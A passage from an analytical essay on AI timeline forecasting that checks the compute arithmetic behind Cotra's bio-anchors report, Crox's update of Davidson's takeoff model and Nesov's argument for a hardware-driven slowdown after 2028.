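The formula partly supports him. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's highest central estimate, based on evolution, was 10^41. At the slow rates, closing that 18-OOM gap takes 71 years if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and 135 years if it never improves. So her claim that even very large requirements might become affordable this century depended heavily on hardware progress. Her lowest central estimate, 10^28, depended on it much less, because larger budgets could close a good part of the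 five-OOM gap.

Scott Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that continued hardware progress is only one of the model's many background assumptions, like the absence of a meteor strike. He argued that the model is useful because it turns those assumptions into a date. He added that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption "didn't end up mattering very much".

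The first part of the reply is fair, since a model can depend on an assumption and still be informative. But a meteor strike is unlikely, whereas a hardware slowdown was a serious possibility that Barnett and others considered probable. The second part depends on AI of that level arriving soon. If it does not, and spending levels off, Nostalgebraist's objection will matter again.

### Crox's update of Davidson's model

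In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer inputs, mostly from Epoch AI. The original interactive version predicted that AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. With the new trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the date moved to late 2034.

Crox and Alexander give different figures for annual growth in effective compute. Crox compared growth of about 12 times a year with about 2.5 times in the original model, while Alexander gives 10.7 and 3.6. The higher figures, 12 and 10.7, are easy to reconcile because Crox used annual growth of 2.5 times in spending, 35–60% in hardware price-performance and 3 times in algorithms, which multiply to between 10 and 12.

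The lower pair is a real conflict, and Davidson's inputs favour 2.5. In his model, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips 19%, and the share of chips used for training 55%:

1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 ≈ 1.9

Algorithms then add a factor of about 1.2, which gives 2.3, and slow hardware gains account for most of the rest. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical compute, so he may have confused the two figures.

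Growth of 12 times a year adds 2.7 times as many orders of magnitude each year as growth of 2.5 times. By the simple formula, that should have cut the model's 18-year wait, from 2022 to 2040, to under seven years, but the wait only fell to almost 13 years. This is probably because the model limits training to 10% of the world's AI compute, and Crox did not change how fast total spending on chips grows. Once training reaches that limit, physical compute grows much more slowly, however fast it grew before.

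Epoch AI's numbers account for only part of the model's move to 2030, though Alexander attributes the move to them. Crox also lowered the computation required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on his own estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, further than the new trends did. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his average over several scenarios was 2030.

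The update also doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because Crox raised the growth of hardware research inputs at the same time as spending and algorithmic progress and did not publish a separate date for each change.

### How much of Cotra's error came from algorithms

Alexander says Cotra's median date, in the early 2050s, now looks too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed a gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%, or a factor of three. The table tests this by applying the formula to the initial rates in her model, about 0.12 OOM a year for each factor, and then correcting one input at a time.

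| Input corrected | Years to gain six OOM |
|---|---|
| None | 16.4 |
| Hardware doubles every 1.7 years instead of 2.5 | 14.3 |
| Starting FLOP per dollar raised 10.5-fold | 13.7 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3 |

Correcting algorithmic progress moves the forecast date about eight years earlier, while correcting the hardware growth rate moves it at most two years earlier. That limit uses a doubling time of 1.7 years, the fastest of the measured trends, and a doubling time of 2.7 years would move the date slightly later. Cotra's low starting level for FLOP per dollar delayed her forecast by nearly three years, so it was a larger error than the growth rate. These figures support Alexander's ranking but don't confirm the date he considers likely, because the kind of AI Cotra was forecasting has not arrived and only her inputs can be checked.

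His claim also looks weaker when spending is included. If Davidson's model projected that effective compute would grow 2.5-fold a year and it actually grew 10.7-fold, the projection was too low by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms account for 0.36 of that, a little over half. Most of the rest came from faster growth in the physical compute used for training, through larger budgets and longer training runs.

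Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no system can yet do. But Alexander reports later research that found efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be discovered.

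Before the outcome was clear, Marius Hobbhahn, one of the two researchers behind Epoch AI's limit model, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as "static singular values" instead of distributions that change over time. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also expected algorithms to improve faster. Alexander thinks distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Cotra did test her assumptions informally, but her results gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecast.

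Distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough. A threefold gain each year halves the computation needed every 7.6 months. The fastest rate among the sources Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months, so a range drawn from those sources would have missed the outcome. A sensitivity analysis can show which input matters most, but the range for that input has to come from evidence or judgement.

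Cotra's starting level for algorithms may also have been wrong. *Open Thread 422* relays an objection by David Schneider-Joseph to her estimate that AI algorithms in 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at her slow rate of algorithmic progress, 20 years adds 2.4 orders of magnitude, which takes more than six years to gain at her model's initial growth rate. Nobody has established the size or direction of any error.

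### Hardware prices after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that hardware prices will soon matter much more. He estimates that the computing speed of the largest training systems increases about 3.55-fold each year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

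If budgets then stop growing, physical compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that gain at the slower rate would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

One of his inputs was that OpenAI's Abilene site would have about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s of 16-bit computing power in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate for Abilene and Colossus 2 together implies about 10^21 FLOP/s each if the two sites are similar in size.

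The 2050 date is extremely sensitive to the hardware assumption because hardware is the only source of growth left in the calculation. Nesov assumes a doubling about every 2.1 years. A doubling time of 1.7 years would bring the date forward to 2047, while 2.5 years would delay it to 2055 and 4.4 years to 2076.

Nesov's calculation covers only physical compute, but algorithms can keep improving after budgets stop growing. If they continued to improve threefold a year, effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year, would grow about 40% more slowly than during the boom, and hardware would supply less than a quarter of the growth. If algorithmic progress fell to 30% a year, effective compute would grow 75% more slowly than during the boom, and hardware would supply more than half of the growth. Price-performance becomes the main source of growth in effective compute only if algorithmic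 progress slows too.

Slower growth in compute may also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years. The commenter also expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

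Another commenter, who thought Nesov had overestimated the slowdown, forecast that in the long run chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and hardware efficiency by 1.2, or 1.56 combined. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would arrive around 2045. But growing chip production helps a developer with a fixed budget only if it makes chips cheaper. The commenter suggested that chipmakers' profit margins would collapse. Nesov replied that eliminating them would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would bring the date forward by less than three years, and only once. If margins fell before 2029, the boom would be faster and the later slowdown more pronounced.

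Spending may also slow gradually instead of stopping. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps, checking the returns before each new commitment, and that each step takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a small number of GPUs almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this lead time. Because the delays accumulate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

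That would slow growth in a developer's spending from about 2.2 to 1.5 times a year. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, lengthening the hardware doubling time from 2.5 to 5 years would then delay a gain of six orders of magnitude by about eight months, compared with five months in the boom. Developers could keep training runs growing at the earlier pace for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the compute they already own.

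The formula may understate the effect of a spending slowdown because it treats hardware progress as independent of spending. A commenter on Barnett's post who works in the chip industry argued that rising factory budgets might have driven hardware progress. He assumed that the cost of a factory doubles every four years and the world economy doubles about every 24 years. Under these assumptions, if factory spending had to stay a constant share of the economy, a hardware doubling time of 3.5 years would lengthen to about 20 years.

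His assumption about factory costs is too pessimistic, since the inflation-adjusted cost of a factory has doubled only about every nine years since 1980. At that rate, the doubling time would lengthen to about nine years instead of 20, and the slow case would take 36 years instead of 24. Another commenter objected that factory output has grown along with cost, so chipmakers might be able to build cheaper factories at some loss of efficiency. The size of that loss is uncertain, but a forecaster who assumes that AI spending will level off should also consider a longer hardware doubling time.
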